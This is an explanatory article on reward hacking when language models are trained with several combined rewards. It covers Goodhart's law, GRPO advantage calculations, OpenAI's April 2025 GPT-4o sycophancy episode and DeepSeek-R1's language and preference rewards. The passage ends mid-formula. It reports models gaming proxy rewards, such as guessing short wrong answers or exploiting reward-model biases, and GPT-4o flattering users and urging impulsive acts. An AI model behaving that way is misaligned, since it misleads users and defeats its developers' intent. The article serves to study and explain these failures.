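# Reward hacking in training with several rewards, and whether constraints remove or relocate it

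## What it means to train on several rewards

A large language model first learns language by predicting the next word in a large body of text. Developers then usually train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a procedure scores each response, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The score is called the *reward*. Developers often use several rewards. For example, they may reward a response for being correct and also for being short. The algorithm uses a single number per response, so they need a formula to combine the scores. If short answers are much easier to produce than correct ones, the model can end up giving short wrong answers, even though the combined score rose throughout training. Researchers have tried various remedies, but it is often unclear whether a remedy stopped the exploitation or shifted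 it to a feature that nobody was measuring.

### Policies, rewards and proxies

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Training changes only those probabilities.

The *true reward* is what the developers want from the policy. For a chatbot it would include being right, useful and safe, and nobody can write all of that down as a formula. So training uses a *proxy reward*, a score that a computer can easily produce for millions of responses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual sources. For mathematics and programming, a short program can compare the final answer with a known one or run the submitted code against tests. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so people (or another AI model) pick the better of two responses,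 and developers train a separate model, the *reward model*, to predict those picks. The usual training formula, named after Bradley and Terry, converts the gap between two scores into the probability that the higher-scored response is picked. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance.

Both sources of reward leave something out. A checker that looks only at the final answer scores a lucky guess the same as a careful derivation. As Wang and colleagues point out, a reward model tends to learn to reward whatever accompanied approval in its training data, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting.

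### Goodhart's law and hackable rewards

The general worry is older than machine learning. The British economist Charles Goodhart raised it about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Exam results are a fairly good measure of what students know until the incentive to score well is strong enough that some cheat.

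Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a definition. Write P(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy π earns, and T(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards form a *hackable pair* if, among the policies under consideration, there are two, π and π′, such that

P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no two such policies exist, the pair of reward functions is unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

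Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen. This is harmless because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. Now suppose the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns one proxy point and one true point, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns no proxy points and two true points. Omitting one more room from the proxy has made the pair of rewards hackable.

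The definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues proved that, once policies may act at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Practically every proxy fails that standard. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this makes the definition too restrictive, and calls for one that separates a reasonable proxy from a score unrelated to the goal and sets a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. The objection seems right for judging an actual training run. A pair is hackable if some switch between policies could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but reward hacking in training means that the run actually did this.

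### Why the true reward can rise first and fall later

A bad proxy can be hard to catch because it often does no damage early in training. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this geometrically. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces. Each reward has a direction in which it grows fastest, and training moves the point roughly along the proxy's direction. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than a right angle apart, this movement raises both at first. Then the point reaches a face of the solid and can continue only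 along it. The part of the proxy's direction that runs along the face may point away from the true reward's direction, in which case every further gain on the proxy lowers the true reward.

They tested this in small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses one square at a time, and saw the rise followed by a fall in 19.3% of the experiments. They also derived a rule for stopping early, which needs an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Those percentages will not carry over to language models, which are much larger. The geometry is still useful because it explains how a run can look healthy for thousands of steps even when the proxy was never a good one.

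El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze the same effect statistically. They write the measure as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ, and ask what happens to G when someone keeps only the candidates with the highest M. The result depends on how often the error is extreme. If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve, strict selection does little harm, because the link between M and G weakens extremely slowly. But if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but not negligible, and the goal has an upper limit, then the very top scores belong mostly to candidates with a huge error, since no candidate can be good enough to reach them on merit. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal first rises, then drops sharply, and ends where it would have been with no selection. Even a measure that correlates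 with the goal at 0.99 can become counterproductive when fewer than about the top 14% of candidates are selected. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

That analysis mostly assumes that the error is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, selection still raises the goal, provided that the goal varies more than the error. If the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is low, selection drives the goal to its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several proxies for one goal might help, because separate errors partly cancel. This supports using more than one reward, but only when the rewards measure the same thing. Correctness and brevity are different things, so adding their rewards cancels no error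 in either.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

Many of the experiments on combined rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt.

1. The current policy writes a group of responses to one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a later report from the same Chinese company, used 16.
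2. A checker or a reward model gives each response a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result is the response's *advantage*.
4. An update to the policy raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

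For response i in a group of n, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ).

In a group of four responses to the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", each response might get a reward of 1 if it gives the right answer, 408, and 0 otherwise.

| Response | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus group average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 408 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| B | 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
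| C | 400 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| D | 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Dividing the fourth column by 0.433 gives the last column. Response A gets a strong push upwards because it was the only right response in its group. If three of the four had been right, each right response would have got only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73.

Some properties of the formula matter once there are several rewards. If all four responses earn the same reward, as usually happens on a problem that is too hard, every difference from the average is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The reward's scale cancels out, so giving 10 points for a right answer instead of 1 doesn't change the advantages. The algorithm also gives the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response, so if A is long and chatty as well as correct, the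 update makes long and chatty responses more probable too. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) also studies a variant, Dr. GRPO, that skips the division and would give A an advantage of 0.75 and the other three −0.25.

GRPO restrains changes to the policy in two ways. It limits how much any single update can gain by changing a response's probability. It also applies a *KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty*, which grows as the policy's response probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO usually includes this penalty directly in the objective rather than subtracting it from the reward beforehand.

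A coefficient β sets the price. When training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL distance, there is an exact expression for the best policy, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, state as follows:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β).

If one response scores one point more than another, a β of 0.5 makes it about 7 times more likely, relative to the other, than it was under the reference model. A β of 0.1 makes it about 22,000 times more likely. A higher β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, while a lower one gives the reward more influence. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's drift without keeping it near its starting point.

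The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether the move was good. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that with heavy-tailed rewards there is always some policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small KL penalty and a low true reward.

### Why developers add rewards, and how they combine them

A correctness check measures only one of the things a developer may care about. It doesn't penalize length, for example, and the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO on problems with checkable answers, grew steadily longer during training. Long responses take more time and money to generate. A developer may also want the reasoning in a fixed format, or want programs that run fast as well as pass their tests. So the developer keeps the *primary reward*, which scores the main task, and adds one or more *auxiliary rewards* for the other goals.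 The *aggregation rule* is the formula that combines these rewards into the one number that the algorithm uses.

The common rules are these:

- A weighted sum multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and adds the results. *DeepSeek-R1* gave accuracy and format the same weight.
- Per-reward normalisation rescales each reward within the group before adding, so that a reward does not dominate merely because its numbers are large. MO-GRPO, one of the methods that Li and colleagues tested, applies the advantage formula to each reward separately and adds up the advantages.
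- Adaptive weights change during training, for example in favour of a reward that has stopped improving.
- A constraint sets a threshold for one reward and maximises another subject to it. The usual tool is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while the policy violates the threshold and falls once the policy meets it.
- A gate gives auxiliary credit only when the response has earned the primary reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) writes the total as the goal reward plus g × (the sum of the auxiliary rewards), where g is close to zero for a wrong answer and opens up for a right one.
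- A penalty subtracts points for an unwanted feature. Lamparth and colleagues took a fixed number of points off the reward model's score for every hundred tokens of length.

Several of these methods are closely related. A penalty is a term with a negative weight in a weighted sum, and a Lagrange multiplier is a weight that changes during training. A gate is different because the reward a response gets for being short depends on whether the response is correct.

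With several rewards, the proxy is the single number that combines them. Li and colleagues therefore define hacking in this setting as a property of the aggregate, and each individual reward may be sound. Suppose cleaning the attic is worth 1 to the cleaning robot's owner, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, and the proxy gives one point for each room. The proxy counts every room, and each point rewards something the owner wants. But the proxy scores the attic and bedroom together at 2 and the kitchen alone at 1, while the owner values them at 2.5 and 3. Weighting the rooms equally is enough to make the proxy hackable.

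### Telling a cure from a displacement

The training curve cannot show whether a remedy worked, because the merged reward also rises in failed runs. Evaluating a remedy requires a measurement of the primary task that is independent of the training reward, such as performance on problems the model never trained on or, where the primary reward is itself a reward model, scores from a different judge. The result should be compared with training on the primary reward alone, because a remedy can do much better than a collapsed run and still leave the model worse at the primary task than that baseline. The evaluation also has to measure features that the remedy did not target, because the exploitation would have moved to those.

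A call centre might pay its agents by the number of calls they handle per hour, although the company wants callers' problems solved. Some agents discover that they can handle more calls by hanging up on difficult callers, so management starts to deduct pay whenever an agent ends a call first. Agents then almost stop hanging up, but three quite different things could explain the change.

The agents may now stay on the line until they have solved the problem, so more callers a day get help. This is *mitigation*, in which exploitation shrinks and the true reward rises. Or the agents may pass every difficult caller on to another department. Calls per hour stay high and nobody hangs up, but no more problems get solved than before. This is *relocation*, in which one exploited feature gives way to another with no gain in true reward. Or the agents may fear the deduction so much that they sit through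 ten minutes of small talk with callers whose problem they solved in the first two. This is *overcorrection*, in which the agents exploit nothing new but help fewer callers a day.

A manager who counts hang-ups gets the same excellent figure in all three cases. A follow-up survey of callers would separate the first case from the other two, and a count of transfers would expose the second. But the manager has to think of counting transfers before the agents think of making them, or at least soon after.

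## Two developers' accounts: GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI and DeepSeek have each described what happened when they added rewards to the training of a model they planned to release. OpenAI released its model, found that it flattered people, and withdrew it within days. DeepSeek noticed a problem during development and cut short the training that caused it. DeepSeek's account contains much more evidence about causes than OpenAI's.

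### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI offered the model GPT-4o in ChatGPT from May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company prepares an update by testing many small changes to the training separately and then combining them in one new model. The reinforcement learning stage uses several rewards, for such things as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

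The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and included fresher data. OpenAI mentions further changes without listing them.

The results before release were mostly good. The model did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so if training had taught the model to earn a thumbs-up by flattery, the flattery would have improved the test result too.

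No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as exploiting the quirks of human raters instead of improving the answers. According to OpenAI, human testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although some said the model "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI employees later gave a stronger version to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who investigated the episode for the *New York Times* in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), republished by Khaleej Times. Four employees said that users of the new version were more likely to return daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The employees' account fits OpenAI's only if that discussion never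 entered the formal testing. OpenAI says that it went ahead because of the positive signals from users and now considers that decision wrong.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

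### Did the thumbs reward take over?

OpenAI says the changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one. The thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.20 higher, and some other change in the update shrinks the primary reward's margin by 0.15. The frank answer still leads by 0.10 with only the thumbs reward, and by 0.15 with only the other change, so a developer who tested the two changes separately would have approved both. Together, they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05, and training starts to make flattery more probable.

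The explanation is coherent and would account for the failure of OpenAI's separate tests, but it is untested, at least in public. The usual test is an *ablation*, in which developers repeat the training with one component removed and compare the results. OpenAI published no ablations and described its own assessment as early. It did not disclose what its primary reward measures or how much weight the thumbs reward had. The rollback doesn't help identify the cause either, because it undid all the changes at once.

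Other causes remain possible. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect, and the new data might also have contributed. It is also unclear how new the thumbs signal was. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how the company teaches its models, and attributes the failure to too much attention to short-term feedback. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI had previously used the ratings other than as a separate reward, but OpenAI doesn't say so in either.

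The primary reward may also not have been working well before the update. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the March version that OpenAI restored had sycophancy problems too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March Sam Altman, the chief executive, was already getting emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If these accounts are right, the April update made an existing problem worse.

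The thumbs reward probably contributed, since it favours agreeable answers and the model became too agreeable. OpenAI's account is consistent with an auxiliary reward taking over, but doesn't prove that it did. To show that, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the thumbs reward and find that the flattery largely disappeared.

### The sycophancy reward in GPT-5

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said that behaviour problems could now block a launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company also scored responses in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used that score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. The card does not give the weight of this reward or the rule for combining it with the others.

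GPT-4o scored 0.145 on an offline sycophancy test where lower is better, compared with 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its slower reasoning model. In an early A/B test, the fast model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI reported all these figures itself and called the A/B results preliminary.

A drop of that size is good news if the measurement is sound, but OpenAI does not say whether the same grader produced both the training reward and the test scores. If so, the model may have partly learned what that grader overlooks. People who had no part in designing the reward could check this by rating the same conversations.

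GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides the sycophancy reward. Its fast model made 26% fewer factual errors per claim than GPT-4o, which is evidence that a model can be less flattering without being less accurate. It also did significantly worse at avoiding prohibited content involving threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity. Nobody can attribute the improvement or the regressions to the sycophancy reward without an ablation.

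Reward hacking would most plausibly relocate to a behaviour close to flattery, such as encouraging a lonely user to depend on the chatbot, which a model can do without praising anyone. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was still working on ways to measure emotional dependency. By October it had an evaluation for emotional reliance, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI reduced responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. But the addendum compares an August version of GPT-5 with an October one, so it can't show whether emotional reliance rose or fell when OpenAI first trained against sycophancy. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also brought back a warmer tone and customisable personalities in October, so the August sycophancy scores may not hold for later versions.

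### DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language

DeepSeek ran an ablation on one of its auxiliary rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and this made it hard to read. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a language-consistency reward, which *DeepSeek-R1* defines as

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning.

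DeepSeek added this fraction directly to the other rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1 for accuracy and a wrong one 0, and two responses to an English question both follow the required format. A right answer with 70% of its reasoning in English gets 1.7 for accuracy and language combined, while a wrong answer reasoned entirely in English gets 1. At these weights, a wrong answer can't outscore a right one just by keeping to one language, and it can tie only if the right answer's reasoning contains no English.

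The DeepSeek-AI Team tested the language reward by training a smaller model for about 5,000 steps, once with the reward and once without it. This ablation appears in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The reward kept language consistency stable, while the model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. Performance on mathematics was about the same in both runs, but coding was slightly worse with the reward. DeepSeek accepted that loss because people prefer readable reasoning.

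This is neither reward hacking nor relocation as the previous section defines them. The developers wanted readable reasoning and got it, but coding performance fell slightly. Whether the true reward rose depends on how much the developers value readability, which no benchmark can determine.

The result is better evidence than anything in OpenAI's account, but it has limits. The supplement shows the outcome only as curves, with no table of values, so "slightly" is DeepSeek's own description of the loss. The test model had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while R1 has 671 billion, and the loss might be larger or smaller at that size. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training R1 at $82,000, excluding R1-Zero and the preparation of training examples, so repeating the full-size training without the language reward would not have been very expensive.

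The scores of R1's intermediate versions give some indirect evidence about the full-size model. AIME is an American mathematics contest for high-school students, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses an AI judge to compare chat answers and corrects for length.

| Version | Training that produced it | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
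| Dev1 | A few thousand readable example solutions | 59.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | About 800,000 examples, many of them written by an earlier version | 78.1 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
| R1 | More reinforcement learning, with preference rewards near the end | 79.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 |

Mathematics and coding scores both improved substantially between Dev1 and Dev2, while the language reward was in use, so this auxiliary reward clearly did not dominate training. The scores can't show how much more the model would have improved without the language reward. The ablation on the smaller model was meant to measure that.

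### Why DeepSeek limited preference training to 400 steps

DeepSeek avoided reward models for mathematics, coding and logic because it had observed that they are vulnerable to reward hacking in long training runs. It did train a reward model to score helpfulness in writing and general conversation.

DeepSeek had its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair of answers four times, with the order of the two answers randomised. It averaged the judgements and kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality. It also made sure that the preferred and rejected answers were of comparable length overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers. The final set had 66,000 pairs.

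Reward hacking still occurred. The supplement shows a run of about 700 steps in which the helpfulness score kept rising while the model's performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. The performance axis runs only from 28% to 36%, so the drop was probably at most about eight percentage points. DeepSeek attributes the hacking to biases in the reward model but does not identify the feature that the policy exploited. That feature presumably wasn't just length, since DeepSeek had balanced its data for length.

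The plot also doesn't show whether the chat answers got worse. The drop in coding is damage to a main task, but a model might lose coding ability while becoming more pleasant to talk to. People would have to compare answers from early and late in the run to establish that the rising helpfulness score was false.

DeepSeek responded by using preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. This is a form of early stopping, the remedy that Karwowski and colleagues derived for small artificial environments, though DeepSeek gives no calculation for choosing 400 steps. DeepSeek also acknowledges that scaling up reinforcement learning remains an open problem for tasks without a reliable reward.

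The limit seems to have worked for R1. The last row of the table shows a large gain in chat quality and small gains in mathematics and coding. The score on ArenaHard, another chat test with an AI judge, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. That result is weaker evidence because DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to generate the preference pairs for its reward model, so the test resembles what R1 trained on. Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models, is a better check. In January 2025 R1 shared first place there in a ranking that adjusts for style, including length and formatting, so it seems unlikely that R1's appeal was mostly due to presentation.

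None of this isolates the effect of the limit, because the final stage also included 1,300 steps without preference rewards. Those steps could have produced the gains in mathematics and coding, and might even have masked a small loss during the last 400 steps.

### What a developer's own report can establish

A developer's report is good evidence about events inside the company. OpenAI had little to gain from admitting it overrode its testers' doubts, and the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries confirmed that there were doubts. The episode therefore shows that a model can pass a large company's evaluations and please the users who try it, yet still have a serious fault that nobody had set out to measure.

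Claims about causes need more evidence, which outsiders can rarely supply. OpenAI withdrew the April version of GPT-4o and has not published the rewards behind it. R1 is easier to examine because anyone can download it. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports 10.9 million downloads by the time *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. DeepSeek also let outside scientists examine its models for that publication, which Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all* calls a rarity for an AI company. But testing the finished R1 can't show what a version without the language reward would have scored, or what another thousand steps of preference training would have done. For those comparisons, outsiders have only DeepSeek's curves unless they train models themselves. Researchers have done this in controlled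 experiments that combine brevity and speed bonuses with a correctness check.

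## Why an easy reward can defeat a hard one

Li and colleagues explain the failure with a small mathematical model in which neither reward is faulty, but one is easier to earn. That imbalance is common in practice. In *What Broke & Why*, agents got points for a correct result and also for things like keeping costs down and avoiding redundant steps, which the paper describes as easier than being correct.

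### Three ways to respond

The model has a single prompt and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. Suppose the primary reward is for a correct answer and the auxiliary reward is for a short one. The policy then chooses between three actions:

- Rambling earns neither reward.
- Guessing always earns the auxiliary reward and is occasionally right by luck. Li and colleagues call this the auxiliary-favouring action.
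- Solving aims at a correct answer, and occasionally the solution is also short. This is the primary-favouring action.

The probability of each outcome depends on two numbers. *Compatibility*, η (eta), is the chance that a response earns both rewards, and it is the same for guessing and solving. The *primary success rate*, ρ (rho), is the chance that solving gives a correct answer in the remaining cases. The table gives these probabilities, with values for η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9 in brackets.

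| Action | Both rewards | Auxiliary only | Primary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Guessing | η (0.10) | 1 − η (0.90) | 0 | 0 |
| Solving | η (0.10) | 0 | (1 − η)ρ (0.81) | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) (0.09) |

Using the same η for guessing and solving is a simplifying assumption, since the probability that a guess is right need not equal the probability that a full solution is short.

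### Why guessing wins

An aggregation rule f(primary, auxiliary) is *symmetric* if swapping the two reward values leaves the total unchanged, as in a plain sum. Then f(1,0) = f(0,1), so a long correct answer gets the same total as a short wrong one.

Guessing and solving differ only in some of the cases:

1. With probability η, either action earns both rewards. The totals are equal and cancel in the comparison.
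2. With probability 1 − η, it does not. Guessing then earns exactly one reward every time, while solving earns one with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

So guessing is ahead only in the fraction (1 − η)(1 − ρ) of cases, and there it leads by the credit for one reward:

average total for guessing − average total for solving = (1 − η)(1 − ρ) × [f(1,0) − f(0,0)].

With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a plain sum, guessing's lead over solving is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. The table's outcomes give the same result, since guessing averages 0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.10 and solving averages 0.10 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.01. Guessing scores higher even though it is correct only 10% of the time, compared with 91% for solving. A bigger bonus for earning both rewards would not change the lead, because the formula does not include f(1,1).

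Li and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that GRPO drives the probability of guessing towards 1 if η and ρ are both below 1. This holds for any symmetric rule that scores one reward higher than none and two at least as high as one. It also holds from any starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, even one that nearly always solves.

GRPO trains on advantages, so guessing's higher average reward matters only if it also gives guessing a higher average advantage than solving. It does, whatever the current policy is, because raising one response's reward while the rest of its group stays the same never lowers that response's advantage.

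Solving can still pull ahead for a while. Li and colleagues computed a run that starts with 50% rambling, 5% guessing and 45% solving, in which correctness improves early and collapses later. At first, guessing and solving both beat the group average because rambling pulls it down, and solving gains more because the policy tries it nine times as often. Once rambling has nearly disappeared, the average lies below guessing but above solving, so guessing grows at the expense of solving and reaches 99% after 10,235 updates.

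The theorem establishes the eventual outcome but not how long it takes to reach. As η or ρ approaches 1, the lead shrinks and the takeover slows down. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, starting from 80% rambling, 1% guessing and 19% solving, the takeover takes about a million updates. An update in this model is not equivalent to a training step for a language model, but a real run could end before a slow takeover happened.

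### When the takeover is reward hacking

A takeover is reward hacking only if the developer would have preferred solving. Suppose the true reward is w_P times the primary reward plus w_A times the auxiliary one. Compared with guessing, solving earns the primary reward more often, by (1 − η)ρ, and the auxiliary reward less often, by 1 − η. Its true reward is therefore higher by

(1 − η)(ρ w_P − w_A),

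and the takeover counts as hacking exactly when ρ w_P > w_A. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, guessing is worth 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 in the worked example, and solving is worth 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.83. If only correctness matters to the developer, the takeover is hacking for any ρ above zero.

With the same weights, giving a short wrong answer stops being hacking when ρ falls below one ninth, because a long attempt is then so likely to fail that the developer would prefer the short wrong answer. This preference is reasonable if a short wrong answer has some value, for instance because it is quicker to produce. But most developers would probably give it no credit, so it is doubtful that a weighted sum describes what they want.

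As a task gets harder, guessing also gains a larger advantage in reward, so the pressure to guess increases. But guessing then does less damage, because the model was getting fewer answers right to begin with.

### How GRPO can erase a small weight

An obvious remedy is to reward brevity less. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a short one earns a smaller weight w. Solving then has the higher average reward whenever w is below ρ. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proved that training that follows the average reward exactly converges to the action with the highest average reward, so such training learns to solve whenever w is below ρ. Li and colleagues found the same boundary for Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the worked example, any weight below 0.9 would be safe.

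GRPO does divide, and the division can cancel the weight. Take a group of eight in which one response is short but wrong and the other seven earn nothing. The average reward is w/8 and the standard deviation is √7 × w/8. The short response's advantage is

(w − w/8) / (√7 × w/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65,

and w has disappeared. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives 2.47 for a lone rewarded response in a group of eight, because it uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven where the usual formula divides by eight. That figure doesn't depend on the size of the reward either.

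The effect depends on what else is in the group. The table shows the advantage of one short wrong response alongside different companions.

| The other seven responses | w = 1 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earn nothing | +2.65 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| One is correct but long, six earn nothing | +1.73 | −0.11 | −0.38 |
| All are correct but long | 0 | −2.65 | −2.65 |

A single correct answer is enough to make the weight count again. In the last row, the division helps the developer, because even a weight of 0.999 would give the short wrong answer the full −2.65. The same division can also heavily penalise a trivial difference. *ViRA* (2026), which concerns agents that zoom in on images, considers a group of twelve correct responses, one of which receives a tiny extra penalty. However small that penalty is, the response gets −3.32, while a wrong answer in a group that is half correct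 gets only −1.

Small weights fail on hard tasks because many groups contain no correct answer. Li and colleagues calculated the largest safe weight for groups of eight responses when no response can earn both rewards (η = 0). Below that weight, training favors solving the task over earning the easy reward.

| ρ | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, starting with 85% solving | GRPO, starting with 60% guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
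| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

The zero means that guessing won even at a weight of 0.001, the smallest tested. The policy in that column starts out trying to solve the problem in only 10% of its responses, so at ρ = 0.3 just 3% of its responses are correct and 78% of its groups contain no correct answer. With a starting share of 85%, only 9% of groups contain no correct answer. Even from that starting point, guessing won at every tested weight when ρ was 0.2 or lower.

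Li and colleagues conclude that no single weight is safe for a set of prompts that includes hard ones, which seems slightly too strong as a claim about language models. Their calculation treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all its prompts. What it learns on easy prompts could therefore protect the hard ones, or a habit of guessing on hard prompts could spread to easy ones. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that in training, when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights.

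The best direct test of the cancellation is *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), by an independent researcher. Wang trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. Agents earned 10 points for completing a task and could earn a small additional reward for predicting what they would observe next. Wang set the coefficient on that additional reward to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In all three runs, task success collapsed to 1% or lower by the end, and the largest advantages showed no trend across the tenfold range. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the baseline level.

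This is good evidence because only one step of the algorithm changed, and it also fits the boundary for Dr. GRPO. The prediction reward could add at most 0.1 to an episode's total, a hundredth of the reward for success, so by that boundary it would be safe wherever the agent succeeded more than about 1% of the time. The match is only approximate, because Wang's agents took many steps per task and GRPO compared individual steps instead of whole attempts.

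In practice, the cancellation fails for very small weights. Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, one millionth in Wang's case. A reward with a weight as small as that constant loses its influence, but no developer would bother to include such a reward.

### Why a gate reverses the outcome

The gate that Li and colleagues propose pays for brevity only when the answer is correct. The total is

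primary × (1 + λ × auxiliary) / (1 + λ),

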